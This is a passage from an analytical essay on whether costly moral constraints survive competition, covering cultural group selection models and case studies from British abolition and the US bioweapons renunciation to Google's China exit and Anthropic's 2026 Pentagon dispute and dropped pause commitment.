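The trolley studies offer some hope, because participants trusted people for refusing to sacrifice a man who could do nothing for either of them. Participants apparently took how someone treats a helpless third person as evidence of how they would treat a partner. But it is evidence only if people who mistreat the helpless also tend to cheat their equals, and Wang and Wu's parochial agents show that an agent can mistreat the helpless without cheating its equals. If treating digital workers decently raises a firm's costs by 10 percent, its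 customers have to pay that much more to keep it level with its rivals. They will do that only if they care about the workers or fear being mistreated next.

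## How have costly moral norms survived among humans?

People have often followed norms that got them killed, so nobody could reward them for it afterwards. Charles Darwin saw this as a problem for his theory. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he observed that a man who would rather die than betray his comrades often leaves no children to inherit his noble nature. The bravest men, who go to the front and risk their lives for others, die in greater numbers than their neighbours. Natural selection should therefore make such men rarer within each tribe.

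Darwin argued that tribes compete as well as individuals. A tribe with many members ready to help each other and sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. He also suggested more self-interested reasons for helping others. People learn that those they help will usually help them in return, and they want praise and fear blame. Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation accounts for.

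### How a norm can lose in every group and still spread

In a hypothetical example, two tribes have 100 people each, with 80 helpers in the first and 20 in the second. Each person has one child on average, plus extra children who survive because of the tribe's helpers. The extra is 0.8 per person in the first tribe and 0.2 in the second. Helpers have 0.1 fewer children than non-helpers in the same tribe, and children take after their parents.

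| | Children per helper | Children per non-helper | Helpers at the start | Helpers a generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tribe | 1.7 | 1.8 | 80% | 79.1% |
| Second tribe | 1.1 | 1.2 | 20% | 18.6% |
| Both together | | | 50% | 54.5% |

Helpers lose ground in both tribes, yet their share of the whole population rises, because the first tribe has 172 children and the second only 118. The biologist George Price found an equation that separates the two effects. For groups of equal size, let *pᵢ* be the proportion of helpers in group *i* and *wᵢ* the average number of children there. Then

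*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*),

where bars and E mean averages over the groups and Δ means the change in a generation. The covariance measures how much better groups with more helpers do, which is 0.081 here. The last term measures how much ground helpers lose inside their groups, which is −0.016. The sum is 0.065, and dividing it by the average of 1.45 children gives the rise of 4.5 percentage points.

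The rise in the overall share of helpers won't last if the tribes stay apart. Non-helpers keep gaining inside the first tribe, and once that tribe makes up most of the population, the overall share of helpers falls too. A costly norm therefore survives only if something keeps groups different.

In examples like this one, the norm gains overall if

*F* > *c*/*b*,

where *c* is what helping costs the helper, *b* is the total benefit to the group from each helper, and *F* is the fraction of all variation that lies between groups. *F* is 0 if every group has the same proportion of helpers, and 1 if each group consists entirely of helpers or entirely of non-helpers. Here *c*/*b* is 0.1 and *F* is 0.36.

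### Why culture makes this easier than genes do

Human groups differ very little genetically. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, cite an analysis of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest genetic *F*, the share of variation that lies between groups, was 0.002. A gene for helping that varied that little between groups would spread only if the group gained more than 500 times what the helper lost. For the customs of four Kenyan peoples, Handley and Mathew found *F* values from 0.087 to 0.215. A norm that varied that much would spread only if the group gained more than 5 to 12 times what the helper lost.

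Migration explains much of the difference. If a quarter of each tribe in the example moved to the other, the proportions of helpers would go from 80 and 20 percent to 65 and 35. *F* would drop to 0.09, and the norm would start to decline. But migrants can adopt new customs, though not new genes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) define culture in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* as information that people acquire by imitation or teaching. If newcomers imitate the people around them, the tribes can stay at 80 and 20 percent however many people move. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* treats migration without such adjustment as a threat to the whole process.

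According to the theory of cultural group selection, norms spread because groups that hold them outlast, outgrow or are imitated by other groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the theory from the 1980s, and Joseph Henrich later extended it. Groups may stay different because people copy the majority or those with the most prestige. Punishment can also keep groups different, since it can make almost any norm worth following.

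A norm can also spread without the members of rival groups dying. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) describes how the Nuer, a people of what is now South Sudan, expanded at the expense of the Dinka because they organized better for war. They killed some Dinka, but many others joined them and became Nuer. Individuals may also move to a more successful group or copy its customs without joining it. In all these cases the norm becomes more common, even if the families who first held it have no more descendants than anyone else.

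### How long a norm takes to spread

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated that a norm would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread through cultural group selection. They based this on anthropologists' records of how often small groups in New Guinea broke up.

Competition between groups spreads a norm slowly because groups rarely break up. Suppose a tenth of all groups start with the norm. In every 25-year generation, a tenth of the groups without it break up, and none of the groups with it do. If surviving groups of both kinds split at the same rate to replace the lost ones, the norm takes about 1,040 years to reach nine tenths of the groups. If a fifth of the groups without it break up each generation, it takes about 490 years. These figures are optimistic, since some groups with the norm would break up too.

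Selection this slow could have shaped customs that stayed useful for millennia. It can't explain how people adapt to a new weapon or a new kind of trade within a lifetime. Copying successful neighbours is faster, but people have to notice which customs made those neighbours successful.

### Cattle raids and strangers in Kenya

If competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should be more willing to help strangers from culturally similar groups. Handley and Mathew tested this among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, herding peoples of northern Kenya who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid each other's cattle. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave, and used the answers to calculate *F* for each pair of groups.

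Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help a stranger or refuse, or could harm a stranger or refrain. For some participants the stranger came from the character's own clan, and for others from another clan or people. When *F* between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would approve of the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best.

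These are strong associations, but groups that lived further apart also differed more in culture (a correlation of 0.93), so the effects of culture and distance are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew point out that differences in raiding norms, the best predictor, were less correlated with distance (0.63). Peace could also cause cultural similarity, because groups that have long been at peace have more chances to pick up each other's customs.

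The study also measured what people said was right, not what they did. Smith describes the Mukogodo, another Kenyan people, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. A herder might likewise say it is right to return a stranger's cow but still keep the cow.

One result doesn't fit the theory. The Rendille more often approved of cooperating with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although that clan was culturally closer. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm by deliberation.

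### Competing firms and trusting workers

Firms can fail much faster than tribes. If a tenth of the firms without a norm failed every year, the spread that took 1,040 years in the tribal calculation would take 42. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) therefore examined whether competition between firms makes their workers more trusting. They measured trust with the survey question of whether most people can be trusted.

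Among 614 American workers, trust was higher in industries where the 50 largest firms had a smaller share of sales. For each additional ten percentage points of sales that went to other firms, about two more workers in a hundred said that people can be trusted. In German surveys that followed the same people over time, those who moved to more competitive industries tended to become more trusting.

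American banking reforms provide better evidence of causation because states introduced them at different times. The reforms made credit easier to get, and more new firms started. Trust began to rise about four years after a reform that let in banks from other states. Francois and colleagues estimate that it rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points for every year since the reform.

They also ran an experiment in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, two strangers received 10 euros each and could put some of it into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each person got back only 75 cents for every euro they put in. The median contribution began around 2 euros and fell below 1. In another version, a pair received its pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. Contributions in this version stayed above 6 euros in most rounds, and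 67 percent of participants said afterwards that people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent in the first version.

Competition had changed what was profitable, so giving generously was not always a sacrifice. If everyone else puts in all 10 euros, a player who does the same receives 15, while one who puts in 9 keeps 1 euro and loses the pot. The result shows that people adjust quickly to competition. It does not show that selection spreads their norms, because no group died out or multiplied during the experiment.

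The surveys have a similar gap, since they don't show that firms with trusting workers survived longer. Trusting people is also different from refusing to cheat them. The most encouraging finding for scruples is that participants became more trusting when either their partners or their rivals contributed a lot, even though generous rivals lowered their earnings. They seem to have judged people in general by how their partners and rivals behaved.

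### Is it selection at all?

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that group selection helps explain how costly moral norms survived. *The False Allure of Group Selection* (Pinker, 2012) argues that natural selection requires copies that multiply, random errors in copying, and success measured by the number of descendants. The Roman Empire won by growing, not by splitting into many small empires that outnumbered their rivals, and its leaders deliberately designed its institutions. Saying that natural selection favoured Rome therefore adds little to the ordinary historical account.

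Henrich replied that models of cultural evolution don't need replicators or faithful copying. They start from how people learn, then calculate how a population of learners changes over time. Whether Henrich or Pinker is right about the word "selection" matters little for the question of who gains share, because Pinker accepts that some cultures have traits that make them more populous or powerful, including the rule of law and tribal loyalty.

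Pinker's objection about self-sacrifice is more damaging. If competition between groups had bred people to sacrifice themselves, they should do it spontaneously, as bees do. Pinker finds that armies have relied on conscription, drill, and soldiers with orders to shoot comrades who failed to advance. Early states relied on slavery and terror. Soldiers who willingly take great risks usually do so for a few friends beside them rather than for their country.

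Boyd's version of the theory can accommodate this, because it predicts norms that benefit the group and that members have selfish reasons to follow. An army that shoots deserters may defeat one that doesn't, even if no soldier in either is altruistic. But the theory then offers less reassurance that competition will preserve moral scruples, since the group's success may depend on coercion.

Stuart West and other biologists object to the claim that selection between groups is a separate force. They explain cooperation with W. D. Hamilton's rule that helping spreads if *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to others, and *r* the degree of assortment among helpers. With cost and benefit measured as in the two-tribe example, *F* corresponds to *r*, so the condition *F* > *c*/*b* is equivalent to Hamilton's rule. Group selection and Hamilton's rule give the same results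 in simple cases, but Smith reports that biologists disagree about whether they always match, particularly when the value of helping depends on what a partner does.

Hamilton's rule helps show why the benefits of a costly norm must go mainly to others who hold it. If a norm helps holders and non-holders equally, *r* is zero and the norm declines unless following it also benefits the follower.

### Norms that people design for their own benefit

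Smith thinks that much human cooperation doesn't require competition between groups, whether by conquest or by copying more successful groups. For example, the fishermen of Alanya, Turkey, were overfishing in the 1970s. After a decade of trial and error, they agreed on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect and left everyone better off.

He also finds little evidence that people blindly follow the majority about cooperation. In experiments they tend to copy whoever earns the most, which often makes them more selfish. They punish cheats mainly when doing so is likely to bring them better treatment later. Food sharing among foragers can change within a generation, much too fast to be explained by the slow replacement of groups that Soltis and his co-authors described. A survey of 60 cultures found that all of them count much the same things as moral, including helping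 relatives, returning favours and being brave. If groups settled on norms at random and kept them, we would expect more variety.

Handley and Mathew answer that self-interest doesn't explain which people the Kenyan norms treat as friends and which as enemies. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while discouraging raids on nearly a million other Turkana, most of whom a herder will never meet. If the norms simply followed herders' interests, they would forbid both kinds of raid.

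This is a good argument against the idea that people always design the norms that would benefit them. It is weaker as evidence for group selection, because peace requires both sides to keep it, and each side may want peace but distrust the other. The Rendille made peace with the Samburu, but the Turkana may have found no partner they trusted.

Both explanations can apply at once, since people may design rules for selfish reasons and groups with better rules may then outgrow the rest. But a rule that benefits everyone who follows it is not a handicap, so Alanya's fishing rights are little evidence of how a scruple could survive if it leaves its holder worse off than a neighbour without it. Only competition between groups, or a reward from someone else, can make up for that disadvantage.

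### Kind to members, harsh to outsiders

The helpers in the two-tribe arithmetic don't have to be kind. Suppose they help by stealing another people's cattle and sharing the meat. The raiders then have fewer children than the men who stay at home, but their tribe outgrows its neighbours. A man who refuses to raid on principle harms his tribe as much as a free rider does, so competition between tribes works against his scruple. Turkana warriors beat and fine men of their own age who show cowardice on raids, and they might not care whether a man acted from fear or conscience.

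*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates how generosity and hostility could evolve together in 20 groups of 26 people. Altruists help their whole group at a loss to themselves. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders, while tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial will fight.

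Two groups are more likely to clash when either has many parochial members, and a clash is more likely to become a war when one side has many more fighters. If 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other are fighters, a clash becomes a war 40 percent of the time. The stronger side wins 70 percent of these wars, and the rest are draws. Each fighter has a 14 percent chance of dying. With a gap that large, a defeat wipes out the losing group, and the winners' children take over its land.

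The published algorithm started the simulation with nobody altruistic or parochial. Over very long runs, the population spent most of its time with either a majority of parochial altruists or a majority who were tolerant and made no sacrifices for anyone. Tolerant altruists, who helped their group without hostility to outsiders, were rare in both states. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread alone, but through war each helped the other spread.

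The warlike state didn't require extraordinary violence. War killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles cite from archaeology and studies of surviving foragers.

The model may understate how well peaceful altruists do in the real world. It keeps each group's size fixed except when one group conquers another, so a peaceful group can't outgrow its neighbours by cooperating well. It also doesn't let people move to groups that treat them better, and it concerns genes rather than customs. Still, it shows that selection between groups can favour sacrifice and cruelty together.

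Hostility doesn't always follow cultural boundaries. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* notes that bonobo groups with different tastes in prey still tolerate each other. Among Handley and Mathew's participants, the Borana were the most willing to cooperate with other peoples. They live in an area strongly influenced by Islam, which has a wider ethic of giving. If the competing group is a religion, its norms may protect strangers from many ethnic groups, though perhaps not unbelievers.

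Of the five constraints that matter most for long-run competition, this process is most likely to support honesty towards fellow members, because the group gains when members can trust each other. It is less likely to support a rule against conquest, which mainly benefits other groups, or a rule against creating servile minds, which protects beings that the group may not count as members. Nunuku's law shows that such restraint can last for centuries, but the Moriori kept it on islands that no rival group had reached.

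### What happens when few groups are left

Selection between groups works best when there are many groups. Among 1,000 tribes, a norm that improves the odds of victory by a few percent will probably spread because luck averages out, but among three great powers, one badly timed illness or storm can decide which norms survive. Groups also have to break up, or grow at different rates, often enough that the better norms spread faster than they are lost within each group, and the groups' norms must stay different while this happens. Easy travel and communication help people copy good norms but can also erase these differences.

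A norm would protect everyone only if the group included everyone. As groups grow, their members treat more strangers as their own, as the Turkana do with nearly a million people. But as groups merge, fewer are left to compete. If all of humanity became one group, there would be no variation between groups, and *F* would be zero. Costly norms would then decline unless individuals had their own reasons to follow or enforce them.

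## What happened to states and firms that paid for moral restraint?

Modern states and companies keep accounts, so outsiders can often estimate what one of them lost by giving something up on principle, and see who gained. The important facts in each case are what the state or company refused to do, what it lost by refusing, what its rivals did, and how it fared afterwards.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

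British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the colonies. For sixty years Britain also tried to end other countries' slave trades through treaties, bribes, threats and naval patrols.

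Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost British society about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
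| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Loss of business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

*The items add up to 1.95 percent, but the published total is 1.78. The difference equals the West African exports, which the total may leave out to avoid counting them twice.*

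Britain's own refusal to profit from slavery accounts for nearly all of the loss. The patrols and diplomacy against foreign slavers cost very little money, though they account for most of the roughly 5,000 British deaths, mainly from disease. The estimate also depends on how much merchants earned from other trade, because a shipowner who gave up slaving and earned almost as much carrying cotton lost only the difference.

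American, French and Spanish traders took over the slave-trading business that Britain left. Slavers escaped British patrols by changing flags, and ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 percent.

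Yet Britain remained the leading industrial and naval power. If a country loses 1.8 percent of its income but grows as fast as before, it still has 49.5 percent of the combined income of itself and a previously equal rival. The damage is larger if the loss reduces investment. Suppose a country invests 10 percent of its income and grows at 2 percent a year, and the whole loss comes out of investment. If growth falls in proportion, to 1.64 percent, the country's share of the combined income falls to about 45 percent after sixty years. This is still a much smaller decline than Britain suffered in sugar.

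### Was abolition really a sacrifice?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian slave economy was already in decline, and that abolition served the interests of British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up little through abolition. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was growing when Parliament cut off its labour supply, and declined afterwards.

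Kaufmann and Pape side with Drescher and call Williams's thesis discredited. From 1803 to 1807, as Parliament was acting, these colonies accounted for 21 percent of British overseas trade, more than at any other time. David Beck Ryden revived part of Williams's case in 2009, arguing that a sugar glut had left planters in serious trouble by 1807. The glut may help explain why the vote was easier to win that year, but it can't explain why Britain kept paying for another six decades.

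People at the time knew they were paying for moral restraint. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to slave owners, which was expected to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. Duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846.

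The antislavery movement also had religious and political motives. Its core was Protestants outside the Church of England, who feared divine punishment for slavery and saw it as part of a corrupt order that included the aristocracy and the established Church. Their three largest sects made up only about 6 percent of adults by the mid-1830s, but they often held the balance of power between the main parties. Still, Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

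Britain also partly compromised its opposition to slavery. In 1846 Parliament equalized the sugar duties, so consumers could buy slave-grown sugar on the same terms as any other. But Britain kept its patrols, and Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the remaining slave trade. Britain's prosperity did not persuade other countries to follow its example. Brazil and Cuba enforced their bans because Britain coerced them, which a weaker country could not have done.

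### Germ weapons and the secret Soviet program

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even for retaliation, and destroy its stocks. Research on vaccines and other defenses continued.

The United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson and others also argued that the United States would not benefit from perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy. Nixon's decision was therefore partly a moral gesture and partly an attempt to keep the country's military lead.

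The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its program in secret. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, and employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

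Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having ended their own program. The American renunciation therefore did little to restrain the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, so neither side had a way to prove its good faith.

The United States suffered no biological attack from the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991 for other reasons. Ignoring a rival's secret weapons can still be dangerous. The United States lost little by refusing biological weapons because its nuclear weapons could also deter an attack. A small state without nuclear weapons would have had to rely on allies or luck, and a general moral objection to killing civilians would have ruled out nuclear weapons too.

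### American firms and foreign bribes

In 1977 the United States became the first country to make it a crime to bribe officials abroad. Davis (2012), in *Why Regulate Foreign Bribery?*, notes that many scholars see the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act as an expression of "post-Watergate morality", meant to restore confidence in American business. Congress imposed the ban on honest and dishonest firms alike, and most had not chosen it, so the law is a useful test of what a moral constraint costs a firm.

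In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), the economist James Hines found that American business activity in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. He looked at investment, capital per worker, joint ventures and aircraft exports, and concluded that the law had weakened American firms without much reducing bribery. This could happen because, if ten companies are willing to bribe an official for a contract and two American ones drop out, the official still has eight to choose from.

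Other researchers found smaller effects. John Graham reported in 1984 that the law had not reduced American firms' market share in corrupt countries. In 1991, Paul Beck, Michael Maher and Adrian Tschoegl found a modest loss of exports to bribe-prone countries outside Latin America. Shang-Jin Wei, using investment data from the early 1990s, found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did.

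These findings need not conflict. A factory owner may need permits from local officials for decades, while an exporter may deal with them only once, so the law could reduce investment more than exports. American firms may also have adapted by the 1990s. I think the evidence supports a loss in some kinds of business soon after 1977, but not a general collapse of American competitiveness.

Foreign rivals kept paying bribes, which some governments let them deduct from their taxes. American business groups lobbied to weaken the US ban on foreign bribery and later pressed for other countries to adopt similar bans, which led to the OECD bribery convention of 1997. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025), President Trump announced a pause in enforcement early in his second term. He argued that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department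 resumed enforcement a few months later with narrower priorities.

### Investors who avoid "sin stocks"

Some pension funds, universities and religious investors refuse to own shares in companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. If enough of them refuse, the shares become cheaper, and anyone willing to buy them gets more profit for each dollar invested.

Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk tested this idea in *The Price of Sin* (2009). They found that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer of these "sin stocks" than mutual funds and hedge funds did. From 1965 to 2006, the stocks returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable ones. Part of this extra return may have been compensation for the risk of lawsuits, such as those against tobacco companies.

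Forgoing an extra 3 points a year on tobacco and gambling stocks makes little difference to an ordinary investor, who wouldn't put everything into them. Suppose these sin stocks make up 2 percent of the market. An investor who buys everything else then earns about 0.06 points a year less than one who buys the whole market, and has 3 percent less after fifty years. An investor who held only sin stocks would be about four and a half times as rich as one without the extra return, but would have taken a much greater risk.

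The scruple may cost even less. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found in 2017 that the high returns on sin stocks were explained by two traits the companies tended to share, high profitability and cautious investment. Other shares with those traits also did well. An investor could therefore avoid tobacco and buy similar companies in permitted industries. If that works, the scruple is no handicap for an investor who knows which companies to buy.

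### Google's withdrawal from China

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine in 2006. In January 2010 it disclosed a cyberattack from China, partly aimed at the email accounts of human rights activists, and said it would no longer censor its results. Two months later it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

Google had about a third of the Chinese search market at the time. Analysts put its annual revenue there at a few hundred million dollars, compared with almost $24 billion worldwide, so the immediate loss was probably between 1 and 3 percent of its revenue. Baidu, the market leader, gained most of the customers Google lost. Microsoft kept its censored search engine running in China. By the end of 2010 Google's share had fallen to about a fifth, and it later became negligible.

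The eventual loss was much larger than one year's revenue, because the number of internet users in China has since passed a billion. But it's hard to say how much of that market Google would have kept. Baidu was already ahead, and Chinese authorities later blocked or restricted many foreign services. The cyberattack and Google's weak position also gave it business reasons to leave, so we can't attribute everything it lost to a moral decision.

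Google grew many times larger without the Chinese search market, but it still came close to abandoning its refusal to censor results there. In 2018, journalists revealed that the company was developing a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly. Employees and human rights groups protested, and Google told Congress the following year that it had ended the project. Employees may have done more than management to preserve the refusal.

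### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

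These limits were narrow, since Anthropic already allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing laws were not written with AI surveillance in mind. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. The reliability argument is not a side constraint, because it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

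In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. After it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise sensitive systems. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

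Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million, a small part of its potential losses. It estimated in court that the full set of measures could remove 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers asked about the consequences of working with it. Anthropic had a reason to emphasize harm in its forecasts, and a preliminary injunction in March limited some of the damage. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

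Losing a customer to OpenAI is an ordinary consequence of declining a job. The government's wider measures went further by threatening Anthropic's business with customers who had no objection to its rules. In a simple model, a constrained agent loses only what it would have gained from the acts it rules out. In this case, a powerful customer could also punish the agent for having the constraint.

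### The courts disagree

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law, along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down models already running on military systems. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and that it remained free to choose another supplier.

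A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. It ruled 2–1 on 25 September to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

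Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand. If she is right about the consequences, the ruling gives suppliers a reason to abandon their scruples in advance or never announce them.

The government's defenders worry about reliability. Katsas warned that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Reliability in battle is a reasonable concern, but it is a weaker reason to bar contractors from unrelated business with the company, as Hegseth originally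 did.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

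The dispute did not ruin Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that the company went public on 19 November in the largest initial offering on record, selling about $81 billion of shares. At the end of the first day, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. A single loss of $5 billion would be about 0.3 percent of that. The offering doesn't show what Anthropic would have been worth without the dispute, or that investors rewarded its refusal, since they were also buying a share in one of the most capable AI developers.

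### The pause that Anthropic would not promise alone

Anthropic gave up a different commitment when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the same month that it refused the Pentagon. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy promised more public reporting on risks and allowed for a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the danger of catastrophe was significant.

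This argument, that somebody worse will win otherwise, is one that a side constraint normally excludes, but it may still be correct. If rivals grow tenfold in a year, a company that starts at the same size and pauses for three months ends the year 56 percent as large as they are. A company that instead refuses two military uses loses some customers but can keep training its models and selling them to everyone else.

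Critics think Anthropic has used competition as an excuse. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organizers cited the dropped commitment and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic's argument is awkward because every leading developer could make it, each citing the others as its reason to continue. Amodei has since called for rules that would slow all of them.

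### How far can we trust these cases?

Most of the actors kept their position, but they differ in how long they kept their scruples.

| Actor and refusal | Estimated cost | What rivals did | Did the refusal last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: slavery and the slave trade | About 1.8% of income a year | Took over the trade | Yes, but it admitted slave-grown sugar on equal terms from 1846 |
| United States: biological weapons | Very little | The Soviet Union built them secretly | Yes |
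| American firms: foreign bribery | Disputed | Kept bribing | Legally yes, with a pause in enforcement in 2025 |
| Investors: sin stocks | Small, perhaps zero | Bought the shares | Depends on the investor |
| Google: censored search in China | 1–3% of revenue at first | Baidu took most of the customers | Yes, after a reversal nearly succeeded |
| Anthropic: two military uses | Billions, by its own account | OpenAI signed a deal | Yes, so far |
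| Anthropic: training when safety lags | Unknown | Kept training | No |

Historians and journalists notice large actors, and ruined small ones leave few records. The Moriori are unusual because so much evidence of their losses survived. Suppose 100 companies refuse to pay bribes and 100 pay them, and over ten years 30 of the honest companies fail but only 10 of the others. If the survivors of both kinds are equally profitable, a researcher who compares only survivors will find no handicap, even though honest companies have fallen from 50 to 44 percent of the total.

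Britain is an especially poor guide to what an average country could afford. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive case they could find, and they know of no other that clearly qualifies as costly moral action by a state. Britain was also very rich. If people in a poor country need 95 percent of their income to stay alive, losing 1.8 percent of income takes more than a third of what they could otherwise invest or spend on defense. Britain may have been able to keep its scruple because it was rich, so its success may not have come from the scruple.

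Mixed motives can bias the record in the other direction, by making moral restraint look like less of a handicap than it is. The United States gave up a weapon it didn't need, and Google left a market where it was losing. If states and firms refuse most often when they have little to lose, the average loss we observe will be smaller than the average loss for an agent bound by an absolute constraint, which applies in every situation.

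None of the rivals in these cases used its advantage to conquer or destroy the actor that held back. Portuguese and Spanish slavers could take Britain's customers but could not defeat its navy, and Baidu could not force Google out of markets outside China. Anthropic feared something closer to such a defeat if it paused alone, since a rival with much stronger AI might pull too far ahead to catch. It dropped the promise before anyone could observe how much keeping it would have hurt the company.

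## Can a constrained agent leave the forbidden acts to others?

After Parliament opened the British market to slave-grown sugar in 1846, a merchant who could not lawfully buy a slave could still buy sugar that slaves grew in Cuba. Side constraints leave room for this because they are rules about the agent's own acts. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of someone who thinks it is wrong to lie to prevent suffering, but acceptable to persuade someone else to lie. If a constraint permits this, its holder can buy the benefits of the forbidden method and may lose much less share.

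### Borrowing under the ban on usury

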